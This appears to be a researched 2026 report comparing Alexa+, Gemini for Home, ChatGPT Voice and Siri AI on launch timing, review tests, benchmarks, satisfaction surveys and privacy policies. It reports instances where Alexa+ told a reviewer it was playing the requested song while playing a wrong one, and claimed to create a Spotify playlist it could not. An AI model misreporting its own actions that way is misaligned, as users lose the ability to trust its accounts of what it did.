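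The HomeView display is the home hub that people had been expecting for well over a year. Thurrott's *Apple Reportedly Delayed its Smart Display to Fall 2026*, summarising reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, said that Apple had first scheduled it for spring 2025. The hardware had been finished for months when the article appeared, and it suggested that Apple was holding the release for the new Siri. Apple put the HomeView on sale on 13 November 2026.

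The HomeView has a 7-inch square screen and comes in two versions. *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026) lists each at $299. People can hang it on a wall or stand it on a table. It plays music and podcasts, shows calendars and reminders, and controls doorbells, thermostats and locks. It can also recognise faces, according to *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (The Straits Times, 2026), which could help it show the right person's calendar.

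The HomeView was cheaper than the roughly $350 Gurman had expected. Amazon's competing displays, the Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11, started at $179.99 when Amazon announced them in 2025, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s Upcoming Home Hub May Cost Around $350*. For someone with Prime, an Echo Show would cost about $120 less than the HomeView and include Alexa+. Apple doesn't sell the HomeView in the EU because of the dispute over Siri AI.

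Apple's new speaker, the HomePod mini 2, went on sale on 30 October with the old Siri instead of Siri AI, which Apple mentioned in the fine print of its announcement (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*). Apple added Siri AI to beta software about a month later. On 1 December, Pandey (2026) reported in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta* that the general release was expected later that month. Until then, owners who want Siri AI need the beta versions of both the speaker's software and iOS 27.3 on their iPhone (Morgan, 2026, *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*).

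Apple has ruled out Siri AI for the first HomePod mini, after a report briefly raised hopes that it would be included (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*). It has announced nothing for the full-sized HomePod. The only hint of support is an image description on Apple's website that mentions a "multi-colored Siri AI glow". *Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?* (MacRumors, 2026) notes that this could be a mistake.

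| Apple home device | Siri AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HomeView | Yes |
| Apple TV 4K, October 2026 model | Supported |
| HomePod mini 2 | In test software only |
| Full-sized HomePod | No, and no announced plan |
| Original HomePod mini | No, and Apple has ruled it out |

The new Apple TV 4K has an A19 chip and built-in microphones that can pick up speech from a distance. Apple could use it to bring Siri AI to living rooms without a smart speaker, as Amazon does with Alexa+ on Fire TV.

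Apple also followed Google in charging for AI features on home cameras. Most iCloud+ plans include Apple Intelligence for compatible cameras, so a family that already pays Apple for photo storage may get these features without another subscription.

### What the seven months gave Amazon

Between 4 February and 14 September, Amazon offered an LLM-based assistant to all Americans while iPhone owners still had the old Siri. In those months, Amazon expanded abroad, published tools for developers and made Alexa+ free on Fire TV. But it could not gain much from Apple's delay, because most people use Siri on a phone.

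OpenAI and Google probably gained more from Apple's delay than Amazon did. Someone who was unhappy with Siri in March could install the Alexa app, but they couldn't open it with the iPhone's side button or ask it to find a message from a friend. ChatGPT was an obvious alternative, and they may already have had the app. The Next Web reported in June that iOS 27 would let people choose another company's AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, as their default assistant, which could help those companies even now that Siri has improved.

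Amazon's lead in the home was longer than seven months. Alexa+ opened more than nine months before the first HomeView went on sale. For speakers, the gap had reached ten months by early December and was still growing. Some early-access families had used Alexa+ for more than a year and a half before they could buy an Apple display with the new Siri.

Amazon may benefit more from its support for older hardware than from its earlier launch. Prime members can use Alexa+ on most Echo devices they already own, while someone with three original HomePod minis would have to replace all of them to get Siri AI on each speaker. That person might consider an Echo instead, especially if they already pay for Prime. But a family that has set up its lights and locks through Apple's Home app has a reason to stay with Apple, and a HomeView would give them the new Siri without replacing those lights and locks.

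Apple's weak position in the home also limited how many customers Amazon could win from it. The Straits Times described Apple's record in smart-home hardware as years of limited success. If few families relied on a HomePod in February, Siri's delay could have led only a few to switch to an Echo. Neither company has published figures on how many switched. Google, which already had speakers in many homes, was a more important competitor in this market, and its own new assistant was still in early access.

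The delay could still have affected people buying their first smart speaker or display. Someone who bought an Echo Show in the spring of 2026 is unlikely to spend $299 on a HomeView that autumn, even if they own an iPhone. Amazon would have to report sales to new customers during those months to show how often this happened.

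## Which assistant works best in tests and daily use?

By early December 2026, nobody had published a rigorous test of all four assistants. The most useful comparisons cover two or three, and some of the most detailed reviews cover only one. On this evidence, Alexa+ is quicker than Gemini at controlling smart-home devices and better at refusing to repeat false news, but it failed about half of one reviewer's tasks. Reviewers often praise Gemini for understanding natural speech and complain that it is slow. Few independent tests cover ChatGPT Voice since its July rebuild or Siri AI since its September release.

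In a fair test, every assistant would get the same requests, in the same home and the same week, and the testers would decide in advance what counts as correct. The test would also need a lot of requests, because with 100 per assistant, chance could easily explain the difference between 85 correct answers and 90. Most reviewers instead use one product for a week or two and describe what they noticed.

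For *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue gave 135 tasks to an 11-inch Echo Show, lent by Amazon, in the summer of 2026. Alexa+ got about half of them right. He posted a video of the session on YouTube, so readers can check his judgments. He took many of the tasks from Amazon's own list of "50+ things to try with Alexa+", so he tried unusual features more often than a normal household would. Some failures also shared a cause, such as a badly connected Spotify account that spoiled several music requests. His score is therefore better evidence of how well the features Amazon advertises work than of how reliably Alexa+ handles routine requests such as turning on a lamp.

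### Timers and lights

The clearest timed comparison is in The Verge's 2026 review of the Google Home Speaker, reposted by Fast Feed. The reviewer asked, in one sentence, for the lights off in one room, a new thermostat setting and the lights on in another room. Gemini took ten seconds and Alexa+ took under three. Even "Turn on the lights" sometimes took Gemini close to ten seconds, and the new speaker responded no faster than Google's older Nest Audio. One request in one home can't establish the typical gap, but other people have also found Gemini slow.

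In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described users whose speakers acknowledged a request for the living-room lights, then did nothing for 20 to 40 seconds. The same request had taken less than five seconds before the switch to Gemini. Doud (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, called the speaker "Solid, Dependable, And Slow" after about two weeks.

Gemini may not have caused all of these problems. A writer for Android Authority called the switch to Gemini "horrible", but their Google speakers had already been malfunctioning for months. Timer requests hung, and a display downstairs answered questions meant for the speaker in the writer's room.

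Google kept releasing fixes, so these timings may be out of date. In August, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) reported that people still weren't happy. On 30 November, *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026) reported that Google had fixed "a big problem" with the Home Speaker.

Alexa+ was once slow too. In 2025, The Verge, as quoted by M.G. Siegler, reported that it controlled lights and thermostats fast enough but took up to 15 seconds to handle other requests. The writer waited more than ten seconds for the weather or a song. The Verge's 2026 review said that Alexa "used to be painfully slow" and had improved substantially.

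Some longtime users still preferred the original Alexa. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg, who owns several Echo devices in Germany, described giving up on Alexa+ after a week. He had used the old assistant for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio, and thought Amazon had spoiled the things that worked well. His review is from November 2026, so complaints about basic commands continued after early access, although Alexa+ may have different faults in German than in English.

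BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, which is favorable overall, warned that some users had found the wrong date or time on their reminders. In Pogue's house, Alexa+ could tell him the temperature of a room but could not adjust the thermostat.

### Factual questions

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, ran the best test comparing ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+. For *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), it chose 20 false claims about health, politics and world news, including foreign disinformation. It gave each assistant three prompts per claim, or 60 in total. One prompt asked whether the claim was true, another assumed that it was, and a third asked for a script that presented it as fact.

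Alexa+ never repeated a false claim, while Gemini did so 14 times and ChatGPT 13 times, a difference too small to matter. Most of the failures came from requests for a script, where one of the two assistants failed on ten of the 20 claims and the other on nine. NewsGuard's article contradicts itself about which assistant failed on ten, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives ChatGPT the higher figure. When asked neutrally whether a claim was true, Gemini and ChatGPT each failed on only one of the 20.

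Alexa+ had no failures on NewsGuard's 60 prompts, a good result for Amazon, but the test didn't measure general accuracy. NewsGuard counted refusals as successes, so an assistant that declined every question would also have had no failures, though Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false. Even if the prompts had been a random sample, which they weren't, zero failures in 60 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

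Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president responsible for trust and privacy, credited the company's agreements with news organisations, its safeguards and continual testing. OpenAI declined to comment and Google did not reply. The audit dates from February, before OpenAI and Google changed the models behind their assistants, so a repeat could produce a different result.

Alexa+ had more trouble with everyday questions, although Pogue thought it was good at the kind people ask ChatGPT. It found him a train from Bridgeport that would reach New York in time for an appointment, and it gave the right number of cases in a disease outbreak. But it credited the actor Ryan Gosling with four productions he wasn't in, including *Mamma Mia*. When Pogue asked how to see his past commands, it directed him to buttons that don't exist in the Alexa app.

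He also asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 feet away. Alexa+ told him to walk, and changed its answer only when he pointed out that he would arrive without his car. Siri, Claude and ChatGPT got it right. One trick question is a poor test of reasoning, but reviewers have rarely given Alexa+, ChatGPT and Siri the same question.

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, written near the end of 2025, judged Alexa+ on a par with ChatGPT and Gemini for general knowledge. The reviewer, Dan Wroclawski, asked it about protein powder and the freezing point of carbon dioxide, but found that it gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. In January 2026, Volvoikar reported in *Alexa.com Is Here. Should You Actually Use It Instead of ChatGPT?* that a colleague's quick comparison of the Alexa website with ChatGPT was mixed but mostly positive.

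Gemini also makes things up. HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* listed hallucination among the speaker's drawbacks but did not count how often it happened.

### Long conversations

All the new assistants are meant to follow ordinary speech, and reviewers generally agree that this is a real improvement. Wroclawski's five-year-old son used to confuse the original Alexa with his pauses, repeated words and "ums", but Alexa+ understood nearly all his requests and answered his questions at length, with pictures and videos.

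People with cognitive disabilities might benefit in the same way, because they would have to repeat the wake word less often and could ask follow-up questions as they thought of them. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term study of adults with Down syndrome, raised this possibility but found that little evidence on the new assistants was available yet.

Fluent conversation can also make a failure harder to notice. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got a different jazz tune. When he objected, Alexa+ apologised with a joke, said it was now playing the right song and started another wrong one. On the third attempt, it named the song again, but he heard 23 seconds of silence. The original Alexa would have failed more bluntly, so the owner would have known sooner that something was wrong.

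The assistant's memory was uneven. After Wroclawski uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, Alexa+ recalled every ingredient and measurement, but two weeks later it could not find the recipe until he insisted.

Reviewers of Google's speaker disagreed more sharply about conversation than about speed. The Verge's reviewer called Gemini "very good" at natural conversational control, and Tom's Guide's *Google Home Speaker review* named Gemini the star of the product after a few days with the speaker beside an Echo Dot Max and a HomePod mini. But Pickr's Australian reviewer, in *Google Home Speaker reviewed*, found it "infuriatingly obtuse". These verdicts depend on what people ask and how patient they are, so a count of successes would be more useful.

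Most of the evidence on how well ChatGPT Voice handles conversation comes from OpenAI, whose testers preferred the new version to the old about three quarters of the time. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), an outside benchmark, tested voice models in April on requests spoken with the hesitations of real speech. Each model had to call a software tool to complete the task. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 finished fastest, in 4.25 seconds, but more often failed to take its turn in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime took 6.89 seconds and was the most accurate. A chain of separate models for transcription, reasoning and speech took 10.12 seconds.

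The benchmark also shows that filling a silence with talk can have drawbacks. A model called Ultravox usually said something like "Let me check on that" before it called a tool. This made the wait feel shorter, but the model interrupted the speaker 48% of the time. It also took longer to finish the task because it spoke before calling the tool.

These results are for models, and a finished assistant may behave quite differently. Alexa+ also transcribes speech as a separate step, yet it finished The Verge's three-part command in under three seconds, probably because of the shortcuts Amazon's engineers had built. The benchmark also predates GPT-Live.

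### Bookings and purchases

Alexa+ has the most reviews here because Amazon promotes it as an assistant that gets things done. Its results depended heavily on the service it was using. Wroclawski had no trouble using it to find an Italian restaurant and book a table through OpenTable. When he ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got his home address and destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he asked for it.

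Pogue had the opposite experience with Uber. He asked for a car to Grand Central Terminal, chose the type and confirmed the trip, and found the result "amazing". But when he tried to order Thai food, Alexa+ kept asking whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats. After he had named Grubhub four times, it was still listing both services.

His attempt to find an emergency plumber also failed. Alexa+ asked when he needed the work done and displayed four answers. He said one of them, "ASAP", aloud, and Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." The speech recognition had apparently misheard him, but with only four possible answers, the software should have been able to identify the one he meant.

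Alexa+ made mistakes in Pogue's tests even when he asked about shopping on Amazon, which ought to be its strongest subject. He asked the price of a MacBook Neo and heard $639, while the screen showed $696. He also asked for birthday presents for a son who was turning 21 and liked football and video games, and got lists of gifts for women. A wrong spoken price matters more on an Echo Dot, which has no screen where the customer can see the right price before paying.

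Alexa+ was much more reliable with calendars. Pogue called this feature "rock-solid" after it moved a meeting from Tuesday to Friday without trouble. Wroclawski asked for an event on the first and third Tuesday of every month, and Alexa+ set it up correctly on the first try.

No reviewer tested all four assistants on these bookings. The comparison would have been uneven, because Google does not list restaurant bookings among the free speaker features and ChatGPT Voice gained its plugins only in September. Alexa+ therefore gets more complaints about failed bookings partly because it attempts more of them.

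### Household routines

Reviewers gave Alexa+ some of its strongest praise for setting up routines. Wroclawski asked it to turn on his backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night. It took that to mean 10pm to 6am and created a routine that ran every day without a problem. With the original Alexa, he would have had to enter a series of conditions in the app. BGR described a single request that sets the coffee maker, a playlist and the bedroom lights to start at 8am.

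These successes are encouraging because the models in *SMH-Bench* were much weaker at standing rules than at single commands. However, reviewers picked these examples because they worked, and nobody has published the share of spoken routines that run correctly for a month.

Wroclawski also liked that the fan came on when he said the bathroom was damp. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa because the old version had become unreliable, and he stopped after using Alexa+. But for weeks Alexa+ did not recognise a motorised curtain in his kitchen that Siri controlled flawlessly.

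Devices and subscriptions from different companies caused many of the remaining problems. Alexa+ could not show Pogue his recent deliveries and told him he needed a Ring subscription, which he already had. It offered to make a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, then played a finale. It had claimed to make the playlist on Spotify, but Pogue later learned that custom playlists work only on Amazon Music and wondered why the assistant had not told him.

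### What Amazon said about the complaints

Complaints about Alexa+ began in early access. During that limited preview, 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* argued that the launch showed how hard it is to rebuild an established assistant around generative AI, because people expect simple tasks to work immediately and every time. By the summer of 2026, Alexa+ had clearly improved in some ways, especially speed, but its connections to other companies' services were still unreliable.

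Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having". Its engineers had reviewed his requests, with his permission, to find out what went wrong. The company said it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others. Amazon could be right about most customers, but it did not publish a success rate for them. Some of Pogue's failures, such as the loop over Grubhub, are hard to blame on an unusual home.

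Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026) called the update a "massive leap forward" that sometimes overshot its goal. Amazon also suggests buying newer hardware, saying the latest Echo devices are better suited to Alexa+, and readers who owned them agreed. Notebookcheck added that these devices cost considerably more than people are used to paying for an Echo.

Nothing in these reviews suggests that Amazon has yielded to complaints about advertising. Wroclawski complained that advertisements still took over the whole screen of his Echo Show and were "as irrelevant as ever", which he thought tacky for a service that Amazon was about to charge for. Pogue disliked the advertisements on Prime Video. This complaint differs from the others because Amazon intends to show the advertisements.

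### What surveys of users found

Surveys include far more people than reviews do, but most are about brands. From March to July 2026, YouGov surveyed current and former users of AI tools in Britain and subtracted the percentage who were unhappy with each tool from the percentage who were happy. Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* reported scores of 46.5 for Gemini, 46.0 for ChatGPT, 42.6 for Alexa and 23.7 for Siri. Anthropic's Claude scored highest, at 56.2.

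Alexa's score is respectable for a product that attracts so many complaints, but the survey doesn't separate Alexa+ from the original Alexa, and Siri's low score predates Siri AI. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* added that people may judge an assistant that came with a device differently from one they sought out.

*Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a different ranking from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, based on interviews with 2,711 people in March. Gemini scored 76 out of 100, while ChatGPT and Claude tied at 73. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it can't show whether people like using Gemini as a voice assistant at home.

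Preference surveys favor the most widely used assistants. Of Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days, 33.7% liked ChatGPT best, 18.2% Gemini and 7.7% Siri, according to YouGov (2026). Alexa ranked below Claude (6.1%). In YouGov's British ranking (2026), Alexa was second with 12.7%, ahead of Gemini with 11.3%. Alexa+ reached Britain later than the United States, so it is unlikely to explain why Alexa ranked higher in Britain. Gemini had the biggest gain in preference among Americans, according to YouGov's August announcement, reprinted in Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026).

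The table gives the best evidence with its date, because every one of these products changed during the year.

| When | Who tested what | Result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Blachez and colleagues: 60 prompts about false claims for each assistant | Repeated the claim: Gemini Live 14, ChatGPT Voice 13, Alexa+ 0 | GPT-Live replaced the old ChatGPT Voice in July |
| April 2026 | *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*: voice models using tools | Gemini Live 3.1 fastest (4.25 seconds), GPT-Realtime most accurate (6.89 seconds) | OpenAI released GPT-Live |
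| March to July 2026 | YouGov, via Insurance Business: net satisfaction in Britain | Gemini 46.5, ChatGPT 46.0, Alexa 42.6, Siri 23.7 | Apple released Siri AI in September |
| Summer 2026 | Pogue: 135 tasks on one Echo Show | Alexa+ got about half right | Amazon began fixing the bugs he reported |
| 2026 | The Verge, via Fast Feed: one three-part home command | Alexa+ under 3 seconds, Gemini 10 | Google announced faster responses in November |

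### Why more use doesn't mean better answers

In its reply to Pogue, Amazon also said that customers were "interacting with Alexa+ more and more". That doesn't answer his complaint, because failures also create interactions. Pogue had to choose Grubhub four times, and his argument with Alexa+ about "Take Five" would look like engagement.

Alexa+ can receive fewer requests because it works well. Someone can now control the lights, the thermostat and the blinds with one sentence instead of three separate commands, and a well-made routine removes the need to ask at all. A better measure than the number of requests would be the share of tasks that Alexa+ completes without a correction or a second request. Amazon has the data to estimate this, but it would need to check a sample by hand because people often give up without complaining.

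Growing use is still some evidence that people find a product worthwhile. Wroclawski talked to his Echo speakers much more after the upgrade because he liked the new assistant. But both his use and Pogue's could raise Amazon's usage count.

### Comparing a phone with a kitchen speaker

A phone is usually held close to its owner's mouth and can show a long answer on its screen. A kitchen speaker has to hear someone across the room while a tap is running, and often has to answer by voice alone. *Google Home Speaker Speaker Review* (2026), from the testing site RTINGS, found that Google's speaker picked up commands well even from the far side of a noisy room. That ability is important in a kitchen but hardly matters for an assistant people open by pressing a button.

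The assistants also do different tasks. Siri AI can search its owner's messages, while an Echo mostly controls things the whole family shares. A test would therefore favor Siri if it involved finding an old text, and Alexa+ if it involved controlling lamps. A tester could compare only questions that all four can answer, but that would leave out most of what people buy a smart speaker to do.

Comparisons within one type of device avoid some of these problems, but the results can still depend on more than the assistant itself. Snyder (2026), in *I tested the Google Home Speaker against the HomePod Mini*, used both speakers in a living room for a week in June and found Google's smarter but Apple's better-sounding, though Apple's speaker was nearly six years old and ran the old Siri. On phones, TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* preferred Siri AI largely because it was easier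 to reach. The reviewer had set the power button on a Pixel 10 Pro XL to open Gemini but still kept having to tap another button to turn on the microphone.

Apple's closest match for an Echo Dot or a Google Home Speaker would be a HomePod mini 2 with Siri AI, but in early December Siri AI on that speaker still required test software. Apple's HomeView display already had Siri AI, so a reviewer could compare it with an Echo Show and a Google display by giving all three the same requests.

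## What happens to the things people say to these assistants at home?

Reviewers can't see what a company does with a question after its assistant answers it, so customers have to rely on privacy policies, which differ a good deal among the four companies.

### What a speaker records

An Echo listens for its wake word on the device itself. When it detects the word, it turns on a light to show that it is recording and sends the audio to Amazon's servers, starting from a fraction of a second before the word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. The servers check for the wake word again with more powerful software and stop the recording if they don't find it, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Google's speakers also wait for "Hey Google" before sending anything.

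Amazon's and Google's assistants can both start by mistake. An Echo may respond to the name "Alex", or to someone saying "Alexa" on television. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode with Alexa+, so if someone hears an answer and then talks to another person in the room, Alexa may treat this as a new request. Google has tried to filter out such side talk in Continued Conversation, but Gadget Hacks noted that Google's announcement gave no rate of false activations before or after the update. A button on the Echo cuts power to the microphones, but the speaker then can't detect its wake word.

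### The four policies

Google publishes its rules in a privacy hub for home devices, and OpenAI publishes its rules in *ChatGPT Voice*. Apple dated its Apple Intelligence policy 14 September 2026, the day Siri AI came out. The table covers adults using their own accounts.

| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | ChatGPT Voice | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company processes requests | Amazon's servers | Google's servers | OpenAI's servers | On the device if possible, otherwise on Private Cloud Compute |
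| How long it keeps sound | Until the customer deletes it, unless they choose 3 months, 18 months or no saving | Not at all, unless the user opts in | 30 days | Not at all, unless the user opts in |
| How long it keeps text | As long as the sound, or 30 days if the customer saves no sound | 18 months by default, or 24 hours with Home History off | Until the user deletes the chat | Not at all on Private Cloud Compute |
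| Whether people may review it | Yes, a very small sample | Some text, but sound only with consent | Some text, but sound for training only if the user shares it | Not on Private Cloud Compute |
| Whether it trains models | Yes, though customers can restrict the use of recordings | Yes, with Home History on | Text unless the user opts out, sound only if they opt in | Not requests on Private Cloud Compute |
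| Whether it informs advertising | Yes, unless the customer opts out | No | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No |
| Where to delete it | Alexa Privacy, in the Alexa app | Home History, in the Google Home app | The chat itself | Siri & Dictation History, in the device's settings |

Amazon keeps the most by default, because it is the only one of the four companies that saves recordings with no time limit. Those recordings can matter years later. Alexa recordings have been used as evidence in criminal trials, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

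Google's policy is less protective than its rule on audio suggests. The text of a request for a reminder to take an antidepressant reveals almost as much as a recording, and Google keeps that text for 18 months and trains models on it unless the user changes the settings. In the Gemini phone app, Google keeps chats for 72 hours when saving is turned off, compared with 24 hours at home. It keeps app chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

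Amazon says its staff review an "extremely small" sample of recordings, but Alexa handles tens of millions of interactions an hour. At ten million an hour, people would still review 2,400 a day if they checked one in 100,000. In 2019, Bloomberg found that some employees listened to around 1,000 clips per shift, as Popular Science noted. Customers can now opt out of manual review in Amazon's privacy settings.

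Google has become stricter about using what people say to choose ads. It could use the text of requests to Google Assistant, but it doesn't use conversations with Gemini for Home. If someone asks Gemini to play a song on another service, that service's rules apply. As an example of how it chooses ads, Amazon describes a customer who orders paper towels by voice and then sees ads for cleaning products. Customers who opt out still get ads, but not ones based on their interests.

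OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, five days after the Alexa+ launch. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the current chat can influence which ads appear, as can past chats and memories if the user allows it. Advertisers don't see the chats, and OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health or politics. Spoken conversations leave a transcript in the chat, so they can presumably influence ads just as typed ones can.

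Deleting a request doesn't always remove everything connected with it. Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did, products the customer searched for and information they provided. It may also keep using a model already trained on the request. Some Alexa users can say "Delete everything I said today", but this doesn't work with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. Alexa+ users have to delete recordings through a settings menu instead.

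### How far Apple's private servers go

Apple's promise is the strongest of the four because it depends on the design of its servers as well as on its policy. Private Cloud Compute uses a request only to produce the answer and then discards it. Apple's staff can't read the request, and outside experts can inspect the system to check this. Users can also export a report of which requests left their device. Apple may record a request's size, the features it used and how long it took, but not its content.

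In a statement that Willison quotes, Apple promises to maintain its privacy protections even when the hardest requests go to Google's data centres. Apple's contract with Google bars Google from training models on Apple users' data, according to The Next Web. Craig Federighi told reporters that requests are "never accessible to anyone" (Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026)).

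The old Siri has weaker protections. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, allows the company to keep transcripts for up to two years, use them to improve its models and have people review some of them. Apple may keep the reviewed ones even longer. It stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so they aren't tied to a customer's account. It is unclear how much of this still applies to Siri AI. The old Siri's terms matter in the home because most HomePods still ran it in early December.

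### The option Amazon removed in March 2025

Amazon once let some customers have their requests processed on the device, which is part of what Apple now promises. It introduced the option in 2021, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. Customers who turned on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" could give commands without sending the audio to Amazon. The setting worked on three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 (AdGuard's *Everything you say to Alexa now becomes training material for AI*).

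On 14 March 2025, Amazon told users who had stopped Alexa from sending it their voice recordings that this setting would end on 28 March. The company explained that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that customers who did nothing would move to "Don't save recordings". Under that setting, Amazon receives each recording but deletes it after processing the request.

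Critics objected that Amazon was taking away a choice even from people who didn't want Alexa+. An academic's article in The Conversation (2025) pointed out that customers who refuse to let Amazon save recordings also lose personalised features. Alexa can no longer recognise their voices, so it can't tell whose reminders or music to use. Amazon replied that customers could still choose not to save recordings and that it was focusing on the privacy controls "our customers use most".

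Amazon's technical reason is sound for Alexa+, whose largest models can't run on a speaker, but it doesn't explain why people who kept the original Alexa had to lose the setting. Some Echo devices can still turn on a lamp offline, through a feature called Local Voice Control, and they send Amazon the recording once they reconnect. Amazon's remark about the controls people use most suggests that it also dropped the setting because too few customers used it.

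### Why the new assistants want to know more

The original Alexa needed very little information to set a timer, but an assistant needs much more to answer "When do I need to leave for Ella's recital?", including who Ella is, where the recital is and what else is in the calendar. Android Authority made the same point about Google's cameras, where a question about "the nanny" or "my wife's car" works only if the assistant can identify the person or car. In May 2026, Google began letting Gemini use saved details of this kind to answer questions about past video.

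When a customer links an email account, Amazon stores details such as contacts and upcoming events. When someone forwards a school letter, Alexa+ extracts the text, and Amazon may keep that text or a summary even after the customer deletes the letter. Amazon also receives the status of connected devices, including changes people make by hand. A record of when the thermostat goes down and the lights go off can show when a family sleeps or leaves the house.

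Some of what people say to Alexa+ can reach other companies. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa+ sends the service information about earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches. This may improve the playlist, but few customers would expect a music company to receive that information.

Siri AI can use personal data without collecting all of it centrally. Its index of messages, emails and photos stays on the phone, though a difficult request may send some of that content to Apple's private servers. Even so, Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first* describes the assistant's knowledge of personal matters as creepy. Some people may dislike an assistant that knows this much about them, wherever it stores the information.

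### Guests and children

Under Google's terms, one person's acceptance applies to all current and future users in the home. The company advises that person to discuss the terms with the others, including children and guests, though a guest is unlikely to hear about them before using the speaker.

If Google can't identify a speaker's voice, it doesn't train its models on the recording or transcript, though it stores the text temporarily to fix faults. Guests therefore get more privacy than family members who keep the default settings. The family can let guests and children search the home's camera history by voice, or limit this to people whose voices Google recognises (Google).

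Alexa saves a guest's request in the history of the Echo owner's account. The owner can play the recording, but the guest has no setting to change. Amazon also warns that anyone using a household's devices may be able to hear notes that a family member has asked Alexa+ to remember.

ChatGPT Voice usually runs on one person's phone, but it can pick up other people nearby. OpenAI designed it mainly for one-to-one conversation and warns that it may respond when people are talking to each other. Their words could then end up in the user's chat. The problem would be greater with the speaker OpenAI is planning, which reportedly has a camera.

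Children's accounts have extra rules. Google locks Home History off for younger children and leaves it off by default for teenagers. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Amazon requires a parent's permission for its children's version of Alexa. It doesn't sell children's personal information, but it does use their recordings to train its models. Parents can review and delete the recordings.

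These rules work best when the assistant recognises that a child is speaking. Amazon's parental controls don't apply on a shared Echo if Alexa doesn't recognise the child's voice. For Alexa to recognise it, a parent has to let Amazon create a model of the voice, and choosing not to save recordings deletes that model. A parent who wants the controls without saved recordings can set an Echo to children's mode for everyone who uses it.

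### Penalties and settlements

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its unlawful retention and use of children's voice data (ConductAtlas, *Amazon Privacy Notice*, 2026). In a separate case, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over employees' access to customers' videos. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Gizmodo attributed the $25 million to both children's recordings and Ring footage, while Popular Science's figure of about $30 million appears to be the sum of both settlements.

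Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a class-action settlement filed on 31 December 2024. Customers alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by accident and that Apple had shared them with others. Apple denied wrongdoing. Apple (2025) said in January that it keeps recordings only from people who opt in, and it also denied using Siri data for advertising, according to heise online's *Siri class action lawsuit*. The $95 million settlement is separate from the $250 million one over Siri's late features.

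In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about accidental recordings by Google Assistant, also without admitting wrongdoing.

These sums are small for companies this large. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Amazon earns $25 million in operating income in about two hours. The cases may have mattered more for drawing attention to accidental recordings and children's data, which the current policies address in detail.

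### Does privacy affect which assistant people choose?

If privacy worries keep people from using these assistants, the effect is hard to see. Visitors to Mozilla's review *Amazon Echo Dot* (2023) voted the speaker "Very creepy", but people who read privacy reviews are probably more worried than most. Tens of millions of people joined early access to Alexa+ after Amazon had removed the local processing option, though Amazon upgraded some of them automatically.

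Apple's stronger privacy promises haven't made HomePods popular. In YouGov's British survey, the old Siri had a much lower satisfaction score than Alexa, although Apple already kept less of what people said than Amazon did. The survey didn't cover privacy, so it shows only that better privacy didn't make up for a weak assistant. Most buyers also have more immediate reasons to choose a company, such as a Prime membership, an iPhone or the speakers they already own.

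Some of the people who care most about privacy may not buy a smart speaker at all, so sales figures would miss them. Others may own an Echo but mute it during private conversations, or use it for timers and never link their email. That last group would be a problem for Amazon in particular, because Alexa+ needs access to calendars and messages to do much of what sets it apart from the original Alexa.
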